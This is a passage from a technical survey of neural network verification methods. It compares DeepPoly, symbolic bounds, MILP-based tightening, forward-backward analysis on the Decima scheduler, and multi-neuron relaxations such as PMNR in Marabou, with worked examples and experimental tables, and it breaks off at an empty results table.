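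DeepPoly's relaxation is looser than the triangle relaxation. It keeps the upper line but only one of the two lower lines, either output ≥ 0 or output ≥ input, whichever leaves the smaller area. Keeping both could double the number of expressions each time the solver substitutes a neuron. When DeepPoly chooses output ≥ input, the relaxation allows negative outputs, which interval propagation rules out. DeepPoly is usually tighter than interval propagation overall, but not on every neuron.

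### What each pass costs

The table gives the amount of computation in one pass through a network with L layers of n neurons and n₀ inputs. The last column gives a rough count for the hidden layers of an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons.

| Method | Growth in cost | Multiplications on ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | L·n² | 13,000 |
| Symbolic bound tightening | L·n²·n₀ | 63,000 |
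| DeepPoly | L²·n³ | 1.3 million |

Interval propagation uses each weight once, while symbolic bound tightening uses each weight once for every input coefficient that a neuron carries. DeepPoly has the same time complexity that *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) derives for CROWN. *Certified but Private* (2026) explains this complexity by two nested loops. The outer loop visits every layer, and the inner loop substitutes from that layer back to the input, multiplying two n × n matrices at each step, where n is the number of neurons per layer.

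The large gap between symbolic bounds and DeepPoly depends on ACAS Xu having only five inputs. An MNIST classifier has 784 inputs, so each symbolic expression has 784 coefficients. DeepPoly handles that many only in the last step of each substitution. For a narrow MNIST classifier with five hidden layers of about 29 neurons each, the same kind of count is only about 5% higher for DeepPoly than for symbolic bound tightening.

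A solver can also do only part of the back-substitution. Singh and colleagues suggest substituting back to the input only for selected neurons, or stopping at an earlier layer and inserting that layer's intervals. The method in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) also stops early, but it inserts linear functions of the network's inputs instead of intervals, which preserves more of the dependence between neurons.

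Wang and colleagues compared symbolic bounds with plain interval propagation in ReluVal, a complete verifier that splits input ranges instead of ReLU phases. Symbolic bounds reduced the average depth of the search tree by 49% and the running time by 99.99%. The two figures are compatible because a binary tree grows exponentially with depth. Going from depth 26 to depth 13, for example, cuts the number of leaves by a factor of 8,192. Splitting the inputs probably helps the symbolic method in particular, since smaller input ranges leave fewer unstable ReLUs, so more of the symbolic expressions stay exact.

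### Swapping the methods in an abstraction-refinement tool

*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher et al., 2022) compares interval, symbolic and DeepPoly bounds in CEGARETTE-NN, a tool that uses Marabou as its back end. The tool uses the bounds to adjust the property that Marabou has to prove, not to fix the phases of neurons.

CEGARETTE-NN first merges neurons to produce a smaller, abstract network whose output is never below the original's. Suppose outputs above a threshold are unsafe. If the abstract network can't exceed the threshold, neither can the original. If Marabou finds a counterexample that works only on the abstract network, the tool separates some of the merged neurons and tries again. This loop is called abstraction refinement.

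Merging often raises the output by at least some minimum amount, and the tool can safely raise the threshold by that amount. It estimates this minimum by subtracting an upper bound on the original output from a lower bound on the abstract output. In the paper's example, the original network outputs at most 714 and the threshold is 800. The abstract network outputs between 1,400 and 1,470, so every input looks like a counterexample. But merging raised the output by at least 1,400 − 714 = 686, so the tool can raise the threshold to 1,486. The abstract network's output is always below that, so the proof needs no refinement.

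The three methods supply only the two output bounds in this subtraction. They don't determine which neurons the tool merges, and the paper describes no change to the bounds inside Marabou's own search. The experiment therefore measures how well each method helps avoid refinement, and gives little evidence about how many case splits that method would save.

Cohen and colleagues ran 20 robustness properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of two hours per query.

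| | Interval propagation | Symbolic bound tightening | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | 397 | 851 | 833 |
| Timeouts | 463 | 49 | 67 |

The interval results cover only 860 of the 900 queries, and the paper doesn't explain why the other 40 are missing. Even if all 40 had finished, interval propagation would have completed fewer than half of the queries. The paper doesn't report runtimes or refinement steps for each method.

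CEGAR-NN, an earlier tool that merges neurons in the same way but does not adjust the threshold, also finished 397 queries. Interval bounds were probably so loose that the estimated difference was almost always zero, which would leave the threshold unchanged.

The gap between symbolic bounds and DeepPoly is harder to interpret. Cohen and colleagues attribute it to the shorter running time of the symbolic method. But a DeepPoly pass on a network of this size should take milliseconds, and even hundreds of passes on a network several times larger would use little of a two-hour limit. The 18 additional queries, 2% of the total, could also come from changes in Marabou's search, because each method produces a different threshold, and Cohen and colleagues note that slight changes to a query can lead to very different search paths. DeepPoly's lower bounds may also have been looser on some queries.

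For the remaining experiments, Cohen and colleagues used only symbolic bounds. They compared CEGARETTE-NN with CEGAR-NN on three MNIST classifiers, with a limit of three days per query. This comparison is an ablation of the threshold adjustment. To compare runtime, they counted how often each tool was faster on the queries both finished, and plotted how many queries each tool had finished over time. In the plots, the two tools finished similar numbers of queries at short time limits, but CEGARETTE-NN finished clearly more at longer ones. The table gives the counts.

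| Networks | Finished without adjustment | Finished with adjustment | Faster without | Faster with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 397 | 851 | 272 | 115 |
| MNIST, 5 hidden layers | 396 | 576 | 127 | 252 |
| MNIST, 6 hidden layers | 230 | 718 | 83 | 134 |
| MNIST, 15 hidden layers | 595 | 529 | 195 | 263 |

On ACAS Xu, the adjustment more than doubled the number of finished queries but slowed most of those that CEGAR-NN could already finish. On the deepest MNIST network, 66 fewer queries finished with the adjustment. Symbolic bounds tend to loosen with depth, so the tool may often have been unable to raise the threshold there. That would explain why the adjustment didn't help, but not why fewer queries finished. Cohen and colleagues didn't test DeepPoly on the MNIST networks, so the ranking of the methods on ACAS Xu may not hold for them, especially as the symbolic method loses most of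 its speed advantage with 784 inputs.

### Using MILP to remove slack from back-substitution

In the small network, DeepPoly's bound of 4.5 is still above the true maximum of 4. Zelazny, Wu and colleagues (2022) attribute this kind of slack to back-substitution adding up the bounds of separate ReLUs in *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification*. The upper line for a1 touches the ReLU only where x1 + x2 is −2 or 2, and the line for a2 only where x1 − x2 is −2 or 2. No input satisfies both conditions, so the sum of the two lines, x1 + 2, never touches a1 + a2. It is always at least 1 higher, so x1 + 1 would also be a valid upper bound.

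Their method, DeepMIP, uses a MILP solver to find the smallest gap between the linear bound and the true sum of ReLUs, then subtracts that gap from the bound. Each of these problems involves only one layer of ReLUs, so it is much easier than encoding the whole network, but a neuron in the tenth layer would need about ten of them. A variant, MiniMIP, reduces the computation by solving only the last problem, in which the expression contains ReLUs of the first layer. In the small network, that expression is 1.5·a1 + 0.5·a2 + 1. The solver would find that its maximum is 4, so the bound would fall from 4.5 to 4, the exact value.

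Zelazny and colleagues give an example network with three inputs, for which ordinary back-substitution gives an upper bound of 6.6 on the output. They report that DeepMIP lowers this bound to 6, the true maximum. Their formulas give 6.2, because the last expression they maximise reaches 6.6 rather than the stated 6.4.

They tested MiniMIP on four fully connected MNIST classifiers, using the correctly classified images among the first 1,000 in the test set. The baseline was their own implementation of α-CROWN, which performs back-substitution and optimises the slope of each lower line. They built MiniMIP on the same code, so the comparison isolates the effect of the MILP step. They also ran PRIMA, a verifier that relaxes several neurons together. The table gives the number of properties proved, followed by the average time per query, including timeouts.

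| Network | α-CROWN | PRIMA | MiniMIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hidden layers of 100 | 207 (38 s) | 504 (123 s) | 581 (302 s) |
| 8 hidden layers of 100 | 223 (88 s) | 427 (252 s) | 463 (452 s) |
| 5 hidden layers of 200 | 349 (93 s) | 652 (222 s) | 709 (801 s) |
| 8 hidden layers of 200 | 308 (257 s) | 600 (462 s) | 625 (1,121 s) |

MiniMIP proved 2,378 properties in total, 195 more than PRIMA. α-CROWN proved 1,087, and MiniMIP took about 5.6 times as long as α-CROWN. Only two of MiniMIP's 3,829 queries reached the two-hour limit, so most of the remaining failures came from bounds that were too loose.

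All three methods are incomplete and make no case splits, so the experiment doesn't show how much search the tighter bounds would save. But the added time gives an idea of how much they would have to save to make up for it. On the smallest network, MiniMIP added 264 seconds per query. That is enough time for about 3,200 states at the 82 ms per state that Marabou needed on ACAS Xu, or about 130,000 at α,β-CROWN's 2 ms per state. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates because the hardware and networks differ, but they suggest that a complete verifier should run MiniMIP at most once, at the root. Zelazny and colleagues also suggest trying fast methods first and keeping theirs for difficult queries.

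### Getting the same bounds with less computation

Kouvaros and colleagues reduced the computation needed for back-substitution without changing the bounds it contributes to the relaxation. Their method relies on the fact that a solver doesn't need precise bounds for a ReLU once its phase is known.

Suppose that the solver is computing lower bounds for the inputs of a layer of ReLUs. Ordinary back-substitution carries one row of coefficients per neuron all the way to the network's input. The dynamic version works as follows:

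1. At an intermediate layer, it inserts symbolic bounds from an earlier, cheaper forward pass.
2. If the resulting lower bound is at least zero, the neuron is active, and the solver drops its row.
3. It continues back-substitution with the remaining rows.

Suppose the small network has another layer with two ReLUs, whose inputs are c1 + c2 and −c1 − c2. Since c1 and c2 can't be negative, the check immediately shows the first ReLU is active. Only the second row needs further substitution, which takes about half the work of continuing with both.

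The check takes time, so a heuristic determines when to run it. The heuristic counts the neurons that the solver's existing intervals prove stable, estimates how much work dropping them would save, and compares this with the time the check would take. That time is proportional to the number of inputs, so the method suits properties that a few parameters can describe, such as a change in an image's brightness, better than independent changes to thousands of pixels.

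Kouvaros and colleagues tested brightness changes on three networks and bias fields (smooth variations in illumination) on a fourth. The table shows the change in running time for back-substitution without search, at different perturbation sizes ε.

| Network | ε = 10⁻² | ε = 10⁻³ | ε = 10⁻⁴ | ε = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyYOLO (92,000 parameters) | not tested | −4% | −51% | −2% |
| CIFAR bias-field network (363,000) | +18% | −16% | −4% | 0% |
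| ResNet18 (11.7 million) | −2% | −16% | −38% | −39% |
| ResNet34 (21.8 million) | −1% | −5% | −24% | −35% |

With large perturbations, few neurons are stable and the checks bring little or no benefit. With very small perturbations, the forward pass has already stabilised most neurons in the smaller networks, so the checks can add little. The larger ResNets still benefit because their forward bounds are looser.

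The heuristic runs the check only at selected steps. In an ablation that ran the check at every step, the saving on ResNet18 at ε = 10⁻⁴ fell from 38% to 9%. On ResNet34, the method became slightly slower than ordinary back-substitution at every perturbation size.

The method also saved time in Venus, a complete verifier that uses branch and bound. On the bias-field network, total time fell by 16.5% at ε = 10⁻³ but hardly changed at 10⁻². On ResNet18, the reported times work out to reductions of 5%, 19% and 25% as ε shrinks from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵, and an increase of about 1% at 10⁻². The paper's percentage column gives different figures for this network, including a 27% reduction at 10⁻⁵. Queries that time out take the full time limit with either version, which makes the percentage savings smaller.

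These results separate the effects of computation time and bound tightness more clearly than the comparison in CEGARETTE-NN does. Replacing DeepPoly with symbolic bounds changes the time per pass, the relaxation and possibly the order of splits, so a difference in runtime could come from any of them. Dynamic back-substitution leaves the relaxation unchanged, so the solver should explore essentially the same tree. In the notation of the first section, the number of nodes stays at N1 and only the added time d changes. The method therefore saves time whenever the work it avoids would take longer than its checks, even if it removes no nodes.

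GPUPoly is a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. According to the slides *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network*, it is as precise as DeepPoly and significantly faster on most networks, except those trained with projected gradient descent, a common way of making classifiers more robust.

Marabou runs DeepPoly at every search state, so a faster pass would reduce the time per node throughout the search. The ACAS Xu networks have few inputs, which favours dynamic back-substitution, but they are far smaller than the ResNets that benefited most from it. On networks this small, the checks could easily take as much time as they save.

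## Using the output property to tighten hidden neurons: the Decima scheduler experiments

DeepPoly and the other layer-by-layer analyses start from the permitted inputs and use the output property only at the end. Tableau rows can pass information from the output back towards the input, but only one equation at a time. Wu, Barrett and colleagues developed a more thorough method, forward-backward analysis, in *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers* (2022). It alternates DeepPoly passes with backward passes that bound each hidden neuron on the assumption that the output is unsafe. They built it into a verifier called vegas and tested it mainly on Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on computing clusters.

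### How the backward pass works

A verifier searching for a counterexample can ignore every input that leads to a safe output. The backward pass therefore bounds only the values a neuron can take when the output is unsafe, and this interval can be much narrower than the neuron's full range. If the property holds, no input leads to an unsafe output, and the intervals may shrink until they contradict each other, which proves the property.

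The analysis has four steps:

1. A DeepPoly pass bounds every layer. If the output bounds exclude all unsafe outputs, the property is proved.
2. The solver adds the negated property, which describes the unsafe outputs, as a constraint on the output layer.
3. Working back from the output, it solves two LPs per neuron, one for the neuron's minimum and one for its maximum. Each LP contains the negated property, the relaxations of all later layers and the current intervals. An empty interval proves the property.
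4. Another forward pass uses the narrower intervals to build tighter relaxations.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat until a round fixes no further phases, usually within six rounds. If the property is still undecided, vegas passes the bounds to a MILP solver, which completes the search.

The small network from the previous section shows what the backward pass adds. Its output is y = c1 + c2, where c1 = ReLU(a1 + a2) and c2 = ReLU(a1 − a2). DeepPoly's upper bound on y was 4.5. Suppose outputs of 4.2 or more are unsafe. The property y < 4.2 then holds, but DeepPoly can't prove it.

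DeepPoly bounds a1 + a2 by [0, 3], so the first ReLU is active and c1 is at most 3. As before, c2 is at most (a1 − a2)/2 + 1. An unsafe output therefore requires

3 + (a1 − a2)/2 + 1 ≥ 4.2

so a1 − a2 must be at least 0.4, and the second ReLU must be active too. In the next forward pass, y = (a1 + a2) + (a1 − a2) = 2·a1. Since a1 is at most 2, y is at most 4 and the property is proved without a split.

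No forward analysis, however precise, could have fixed this phase, because a1 − a2 ranges from −2 to 2 over all permitted inputs. The lower bound of 0.4 applies only to unsafe outputs.

### The Decima queries and the four configurations

Decima is a graph neural network (GNN), which processes data arranged as nodes and connections. Each job is a graph of stages, some of which have to wait for others. The network combines information from connected stages, scores every stage that is ready to run, and schedules the highest-scoring one. Written out as an ordinary network, it has 140 layers, counting weighted sums and Leaky ReLU activations separately.

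Wu and colleagues checked strategy-proofness, which means that the owner of a job can't get it scheduled next by exaggerating its size. In each query, the owner can multiply the estimated total duration and the number of tasks of the job's ready stages by up to 20, as long as the average task duration doesn't fall. The property holds if none of these stages then gets the highest score.

The 66 queries with 5 jobs had a median of 5,845 activations, and the 232 queries with 10 jobs had a median of 10,997. To make the queries challenging, Wu and colleagues chose moments when the two leading jobs had similar scores and let the owner of the second job exaggerate. Each run used 32 threads and had a one-hour limit.

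They compared four configurations:

- **F** runs DeepPoly once and then, if necessary, the MILP solver Gurobi with DeepPoly's bounds.
- **F+B1** adds one backward pass and a second forward pass before Gurobi.
- **F+BC** repeats the backward and forward passes until the stopping condition holds.
- **A+F+BC** adds node abstraction, which checks several of the job's stages together.

The first three form a clean ablation of the forward-backward analysis because they all end with the same complete solver. The table reports the number of queries solved and the total time spent on them. The last column is calculated from these figures and counts each unsolved query as a full hour.

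| Queries | Configuration | Solved | Total time on solved queries (s) | Average per solved query (s) | Average with timeouts (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 jobs (66) | F | 26 | 32,742 | 1,259 | 2,678 |
| | F+B1 | 46 | 31,147 | 677 | 1,563 |
| | F+BC | 49 | 38,080 | 777 | 1,504 |
| 10 jobs (232) | F | 207 | 45,662 | 221 | 585 |
| | F+B1 | 224 | 46,201 | 206 | 323 |
| | F+BC | 226 | 73,295 | 324 | 409 |

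A single round accounts for most of the benefit. With 5 jobs, F+B1 solved 20 more queries than F and used less time in total on solved queries. With 10 jobs, it solved 17 more queries and used only 539 more seconds. Both comparisons suggest that F+B1 was also faster on many of the queries F could already solve.

With further rounds, the solver solved only five more queries, and it was slower on average on the 10-job queries. Even if the two additional 10-job queries had each taken the full hour, the other 224 would have taken about 89 seconds longer on average than with F+B1, assuming both configurations solved those 224.

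In the cactus plot, F solves some easy queries sooner, but both forward-backward configurations have clearly solved more queries after about 100 seconds. F+BC overtakes F+B1 only after about 1,000 seconds. Wu and colleagues gave both forward-backward configurations two hours on the 23 queries that remained unsolved, and F+B1 solved one while F+BC solved four. The researchers recommend F+BC when computing resources are not a concern.

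F solved 89% of the 10-job queries but only 39% of the 5-job queries, so the larger networks were not harder to verify. Only one job's features vary in each query, and Decima computes each stage's information within its own job, so many of the additional activations in the 10-job networks probably have fixed inputs. This makes the number of activations a poor guide to difficulty, although it doesn't explain why the 5-job queries were so much harder.

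The paper doesn't report how many phases each backward pass fixed or how many nodes Gurobi explored, so readers have to infer the reduction in search from the solving times. It also doesn't separate SAT from UNSAT results by configuration. It reports overall totals of 257 queries proved, 20 disproved and 28 unknown, but these add up to 305 rather than 298.

### Proofs without complete search, on Decima and on MNIST

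To measure how often the analysis proves a property by itself, Wu and colleagues ran the first three configurations without Gurobi.

This experiment reduced the largest permitted exaggeration from 20 times to 8. At larger values, the analysis alone usually failed to prove the property, and below 1.5 a forward pass was usually enough. The backward pass therefore had an unusually good chance to make a difference here. This also suggests that most of the gain in the main experiment came from giving Gurobi better bounds.

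They also tested two fully connected MNIST classifiers with Leaky ReLUs, which had 5 and 8 hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The queries allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, for 100 correctly classified images per network. The table gives the number and share of queries solved without complete search, followed by the average time per solved query.

| Queries | Forward only | One round | Until the stopping condition |
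|---|---|---|---|
| Decima, 5 jobs (66) | 0 | 22 (33%), 12 s | 25 (38%), 18 s |
| Decima, 10 jobs (232) | 0 | 83 (36%), 38 s | 94 (41%), 51 s |
| MNIST, 5 hidden layers (100) | 31 (31%), 0.9 s | 52 (52%), 1.4 s | 56 (56%), 2.4 s |
| MNIST, 8 hidden layers (100) | 24 (24%), 1.5 s | 43 (43%), 2.3 s | 46 (46%), 3.8 s |

Repeated rounds of tightening raised the share of queries proved from zero to 40% on Decima and from 27.5% to 51% on MNIST. The larger gain on Decima fits the explanation that bounds become looser as a forward pass moves through many layers. The backward pass starts at the output, where the negated property is exact, so it can tighten the last layers even when the forward bounds are loose.

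However, the comparison doesn't isolate depth, because the two kinds of network also have different properties and layer widths. Wu and colleagues also selected the Decima queries and the size of the exaggeration to be challenging for a forward pass. The deeper of the two MNIST networks gained slightly less, with 22 more proofs compared with 25.

The MNIST experiment also doesn't show whether the tighter bounds help a complete solver. When Shmuel and Katz used forward-backward analysis as Marabou's initial pass on the same two architectures, Marabou solved as many queries as it did with DeepPoly, 97 and 33 out of 100. Marabou's search can evidently prove many properties that DeepPoly alone can't, so it may have been able to prove a property without the backward pass.

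### What node abstraction contributes

Node abstraction reduces the number of separate checks but doesn't tighten bounds. A job with four ready stages can break strategy-proofness in four ways, because any of the four might get the highest score. F+BC checks each one separately.

Decima scores every stage by applying the same small network to a list of numbers that describes the stage. Node abstraction replaces several of these lists with a single one whose intervals cover them all. In a simplified example with one number per stage, three stages have the intervals [−2, 2], [−1, 3] and [3, 5], which combine into [−2, 5]. If no value in the combined interval can produce the highest score, one check covers all three stages.

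If the combined check fails, vegas removes the stage that widens the combined range the most, which here is the third. The solver checks that stage separately and retries the combined check on the other two with [−2, 3]. The combined intervals are looser than the originals, so the method saves time only if the combined checks succeed often enough.

Wu and colleagues tested it on queries where the job had at least four ready stages.

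| Queries | F+BC | A+F+BC |
|---|---|---|
| 5 jobs (26) | 18 solved, 20,600 s in total | 19 solved, 13,112 s in total |
| 10 jobs (66) | 66 solved, 33,061 s in total | 66 solved, 16,028 s in total |

Both configurations solved all the 10-job queries, so their total times are comparable, and node abstraction halved the total. Most queries ran two to four times faster, but in two cases the joint checks kept failing and the method ran no faster or even slower.

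The forward-backward analysis increased the number of queries solved from 233 to 275 on the full set of 298. Node abstraction added only one solved query on the subset of 92, but it saved a lot of time. Wu and colleagues didn't test node abstraction with a forward pass alone, so it's unclear whether it would work as well without the tighter bounds.

### When the property reaches early layers

The negated property is most informative when the forward bounds barely fail to rule it out. In the small network, if outputs of t or more are unsafe, the backward pass gives a1 − a2 ≥ 2t − 8. For t = 4.2 this lower bound is 0.4, which is positive and so fixes the neuron's phase. For t = 3.8 it is −0.4, so the neuron stays unstable. For t = 3 it is −2, the same bound DeepPoly already gives.

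Wide layers also weaken the effect, because other neurons can compensate for a low value in one of them. Suppose an output is the sum of two neurons that each lie in [0, 1], and an unsafe output is at least 90% of the maximum. The sum must be at least 1.8, so each neuron must be at least 0.8. With 100 such neurons, the sum must be at least 90, but 99 of them can contribute up to 99, so the remaining one can be 0 and the backward pass cannot tighten the bounds of any single neuron.

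This may be another reason for the larger gain on Decima. The networks that Decima applies to each stage have layers of only 8 to 32 neurons, compared with 100 in the MNIST classifiers, although the full scheduler contains many copies of these networks side by side.

How much the property tightens the hidden neurons' bounds also depends on its form. When vegas checks one of the job's stages, an output is unsafe only if that stage outscores every ready stage of the other jobs, so all these inequalities restrict the hidden neurons together. For a digit classifier, an output is unsafe if any of the nine wrong classes outscores the correct one. A solver can check each wrong class separately, but it then has only one inequality to use at a time, and the bounds it finds for one class don't hold for the others.

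Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, tested an object-detection network whose unsafe outputs have to satisfy several constraints at once, and they consider this kind of property well suited to backward tightening. Their method, INVPROP, adds output constraints to α,β-CROWN without an LP solver. It builds on the fact that in the small network, 4.2 − y is never positive when the output is unsafe. So for any γ ≥ 0,

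a1 − a2 ≥ (a1 − a2) + γ(4.2 − y)

Back-substitution can bound the right-hand side over all permitted inputs. The lower bound is −2 with γ = 0, which is the ordinary bound, −0.3 with γ = 1, and 0.4 with γ = 2, which is the same as the LP bound. INVPROP searches for good values of γ by gradient ascent on a GPU.

INVPROP also uses the layers before a neuron, which Wu and colleagues' LPs omit. Kotha and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1), where x lies in [−2, 2] and the outputs of interest lie between 1 and 1.02. The output constraint alone shows only that x ≤ 1.02. Adding the fact that both ReLUs depend on the same x restricts x to [0, 0.01].

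A linear relaxation needs several rounds to approach this interval. The first round gives [−1.2, 0.01], and the second raises the lower bound to about −0.014. Each new interval tightens the relaxations for the next round, so one backward pass may not be enough.

### When the LPs take more time than they save

With 10,997 activations, a full backward pass solves at least 22,000 LPs. On the 10-job queries proved without Gurobi, one round took 38 seconds on average with 32 threads, which could mean up to 20 minutes of processor time. When DeepPoly and Gurobi can solve a query in a few seconds, a round takes longer than it could save.

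The LPs for early layers are the largest, because they contain the relaxations of every later layer. They are often also the least informative, because more relaxations separate those layers from the property. Later rounds repeat the work on all layers but may fix only a few more phases. Wu and colleagues mention that a solver could tighten only selected neurons, but they didn't test this.

The ablation does not test the same LPs without the negated property. Such a test would probably show little gain, because these LPs contain no constraints from earlier layers, unlike the per-neuron LPs that some MILP-based verifiers solve from the input side. The property is therefore probably essential to the gain, although the second forward pass also contributes.

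Repeatedly tightening every layer with INVPROP takes time that grows with the square of the network's depth, so Kotha and colleagues applied it only to the last two intermediate layers of the object-detection network, which has 167,000 neurons. Of the 464 queries, they first removed the 348 that α,β-CROWN could prove in under four seconds without tightening any intermediate bounds. Of the remaining 116, α,β-CROWN proved 48 within five minutes. With INVPROP it proved six more, and almost all the queries it could solve took less time.

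Applying output constraints to all layers of four MNIST networks raised the number of properties proved from 149 to 154 out of 200. The average time fell on three networks and rose from 6.7 to 8.7 seconds on the fourth. DeepSRGR, an earlier tool that uses output constraints with an LP solver, proved 133 of the same properties, with average times between 781 and 8,960 seconds. The tools differ in more than their use of LPs, so this comparison isn't an ablation, but the gap suggests that a GPU method can make output constraints worthwhile on queries where solving thousands of separate LPs would take too long.

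## Bounds over groups of neurons at the start of Marabou's search

DeepPoly and forward-backward analysis relax each unstable neuron separately, so they ignore how neurons in the same layer depend on one another. Spending more time on the same relaxation can't recover that information. To address this, Shmuel and Katz tested partial multi-neuron relaxation (PMNR) in Marabou. PMNR computes joint bounds for two or three selected neurons before the search begins.

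### The precision limit of separate relaxations

Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, illustrate the problem with a network that has the same first layer as the small network in the earlier sections. Its inputs x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1], and it computes:

- a1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- a2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- z = a1 + 2·a2

The true maximum of z is 4, at x1 = 1 and x2 = −1. There the first ReLU's input is 0, so a1 is 0. But the triangle relaxation on [−2, 2] allows any output up to 1 when the input is 0, so it permits a1 = 1 together with a2 = 2, which gives z = 5. Even an LP with the full triangle for both neurons therefore can't prove that z is at most 4.

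A joint relaxation of the two neurons adds the inequality a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + 1. This holds because a1 + a2 always equals 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 or 2·x1, and none of these exceeds x1 + 1. So a1 + a2 is at most 2, and since a2 is also at most 2, z is at most 4.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, measured how much precision is lost by relaxing each activation separately in MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve LPs with the tightest such relaxation of every activation. The perturbations they could prove safe were only slightly larger than those proved safe by a much faster method. An attack found real counterexamples only at perturbations 1.5 to 5 times as large as those the LPs proved safe. The attack may have missed some smaller counterexamples, but the relaxation also fell short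 of exact MILP results.

This limit applies to relaxations that treat a ReLU as a function of one number, its input. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, discuss the function max(x1, x2), written as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) with both inputs in [0, 1]. Its maximum is 1, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. Grouping unstable neurons doesn't help because there is only one. The inequality ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2 gives the exact bound by relating the ReLU to x2, one of the values that feed into it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) derives such inequalities for single neurons from the weighted sum before the ReLU and the range of each input, so joint bounds are not the only way past the limit.

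### What joint relaxations cost and what they can't do

The tightest joint relaxation of n unstable ReLUs has to cover up to 2^n combinations of phases, so computing it for a whole layer is infeasible. *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier* introduces k-ReLU, which jointly relaxes groups of k neurons instead. On an MNIST classifier with nine layers of 200 neurons, pairs reduced the volume of the box containing all possible outputs from 4.5 × 10¹⁴ to 5.1 × 10⁷, and groups of three reduced it to 3.0 × 10⁵. The box has ten dimensions, so the interval for each output became, on average, about five times narrower with pairs and eight times narrower with groups of three. On a smaller convolutional network, joint relaxation raised the number of images proved robust from 20 to 35 out of 100.

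*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) sped up the computation by approximating each group's joint relaxation. It can process up to a hundred times as many groups as k-ReLU, and the groups can overlap.

But many of these groups may be unnecessary. In *Boosting Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxation for Neural Network Verification*, Tang, Zheng and Liu (2023) estimated how loose each group's relaxation would be and skipped the loosest. On a CIFAR-10 network, this cut the average number of groups from 7,000 to 1,100 and the average time from 408 to 199 seconds, and the verifier still proved 158 of 161 properties. This supports the idea behind PMNR that a small selection of groups can provide much of the precision. However, these verifiers make no case splits, so the results don't measure how much search the bounds save.

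Joint relaxations also can't replace the search. In an example by Mao and colleagues, two hidden neurons, u1 and u2, can take the values (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never (1, 1). The later layers compute |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, whose true minimum is 1. Any convex relaxation that contains the two reachable points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the expression is 0. A verifier that relaxes one layer at a time therefore can't rule out an output of 0, even if it treats all the neurons in the layer jointly.

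### How PMNR selects and bounds neurons

PMNR has four steps:

1. DeepPoly bounds every neuron. If the bounds already exclude unsafe outputs, the property holds and the solver stops.
2. A heuristic selects two or three unstable neurons from one layer.
3. The solver computes joint linear bounds for these neurons.
4. LPs that include the joint bounds tighten the intervals of neurons throughout the network.

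The solver repeats these steps for up to ten rounds, or until the LPs no longer improve any bound.

Shmuel and Katz adapted the selection heuristic from a branching rule. Branching rules select neurons whose relaxations are too loose, and these neurons should also benefit from joint bounds. For each unstable neuron, the heuristic computes linear bounds on the network's output separately for each phase. The neuron's score is the average width of the resulting output range. The heuristic selects the layer with the highest total score, then the highest-scoring neurons in that layer.

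Each joint bound limits a sum or difference of the gaps between the neurons' outputs and their relaxation lines. There are 4 such combinations for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four, so the method considers at most three neurons at a time. For each combination, the solver uses a gradient method based on INVPROP to search for the tightest valid constant. To tighten the bound, it repeats the calculation for every possible assignment of phases, since each ReLU is exactly linear once its phase is fixed. It keeps the loosest result so that the bound holds whichever phases occur.

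This calculation sometimes shows that a combination of phases is impossible. Shmuel and Katz suggest passing these combinations to the search so it can rule them out, but they haven't tested this.

Their worked example has inputs x1 and x2 in [−1, 1] and a first layer of absolute values:

- p = |x1 + 1|
- q = |2·x1 − 3·x2|
- r = |x2|

The rest of the network computes:

- s = p + q − r
- t = 2 − p + q − 5·r
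- y = 26.1 − ReLU(s) − 3·ReLU(t)

An output is unsafe if y is negative. DeepPoly bounds s by [−1, 7] and t by [−5, 7], so both ReLUs are unstable. Adding their upper lines gives

ReLU(s) + ReLU(t) ≤ (7/8)·s + (7/12)·t + 3.79

With these lines, DeepPoly finds that y lies in [−0.15, 40.1], which doesn't exclude a negative output.

The constant 3.79 contains the same kind of slack that DeepMIP removes, because no input takes both s and t to an end of their intervals. For example, s can reach 7 only if p = 2, and t can reach 7 only if p = 0. PMNR's joint bound lowers the constant to 3.54, which raises the lower bound on y from −0.15 to 0.1 and proves the property. The upper bound falls to 26.1 because the LPs also recover that the ReLU outputs can't be negative.

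The true minimum of y is 12.1, so the joint bound closed only about 2% of the gap between the lower bound and the minimum. That was enough for the proof here because DeepPoly's bound had fallen just short.

Shmuel and Katz also built PMNR-ALL, which groups consecutive unstable neurons in every layer and so covers nearly all of them. In the example, it computes 12 joint bounds instead of 8 and reaches the same output interval.

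### Results on six MNIST classifiers

The main experiment compared three ways of computing Marabou's initial bounds on 344 robustness queries. In all three, Marabou used DeepPoly at every later node, whereas some other verifiers use joint constraints throughout the search. Each run had two processor cores, 4 GB of memory and a time limit of 14,100 seconds.

Two of the networks had 100 queries each, based on 100 test images. The other four had 36 queries each, all based on the same image with four perturbation sizes, so the results for these networks may depend heavily on that image.

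The table gives the number of queries solved and, in brackets, the average time over those queries. The figures here come from the paper's tables, which disagree with its text in places. For example, the text gives 156 as the number of queries DeepPoly solved on the piecewise-linear networks, but the table entries add up to 174.

| Network | Queries | DeepPoly | PMNR | PMNR-ALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
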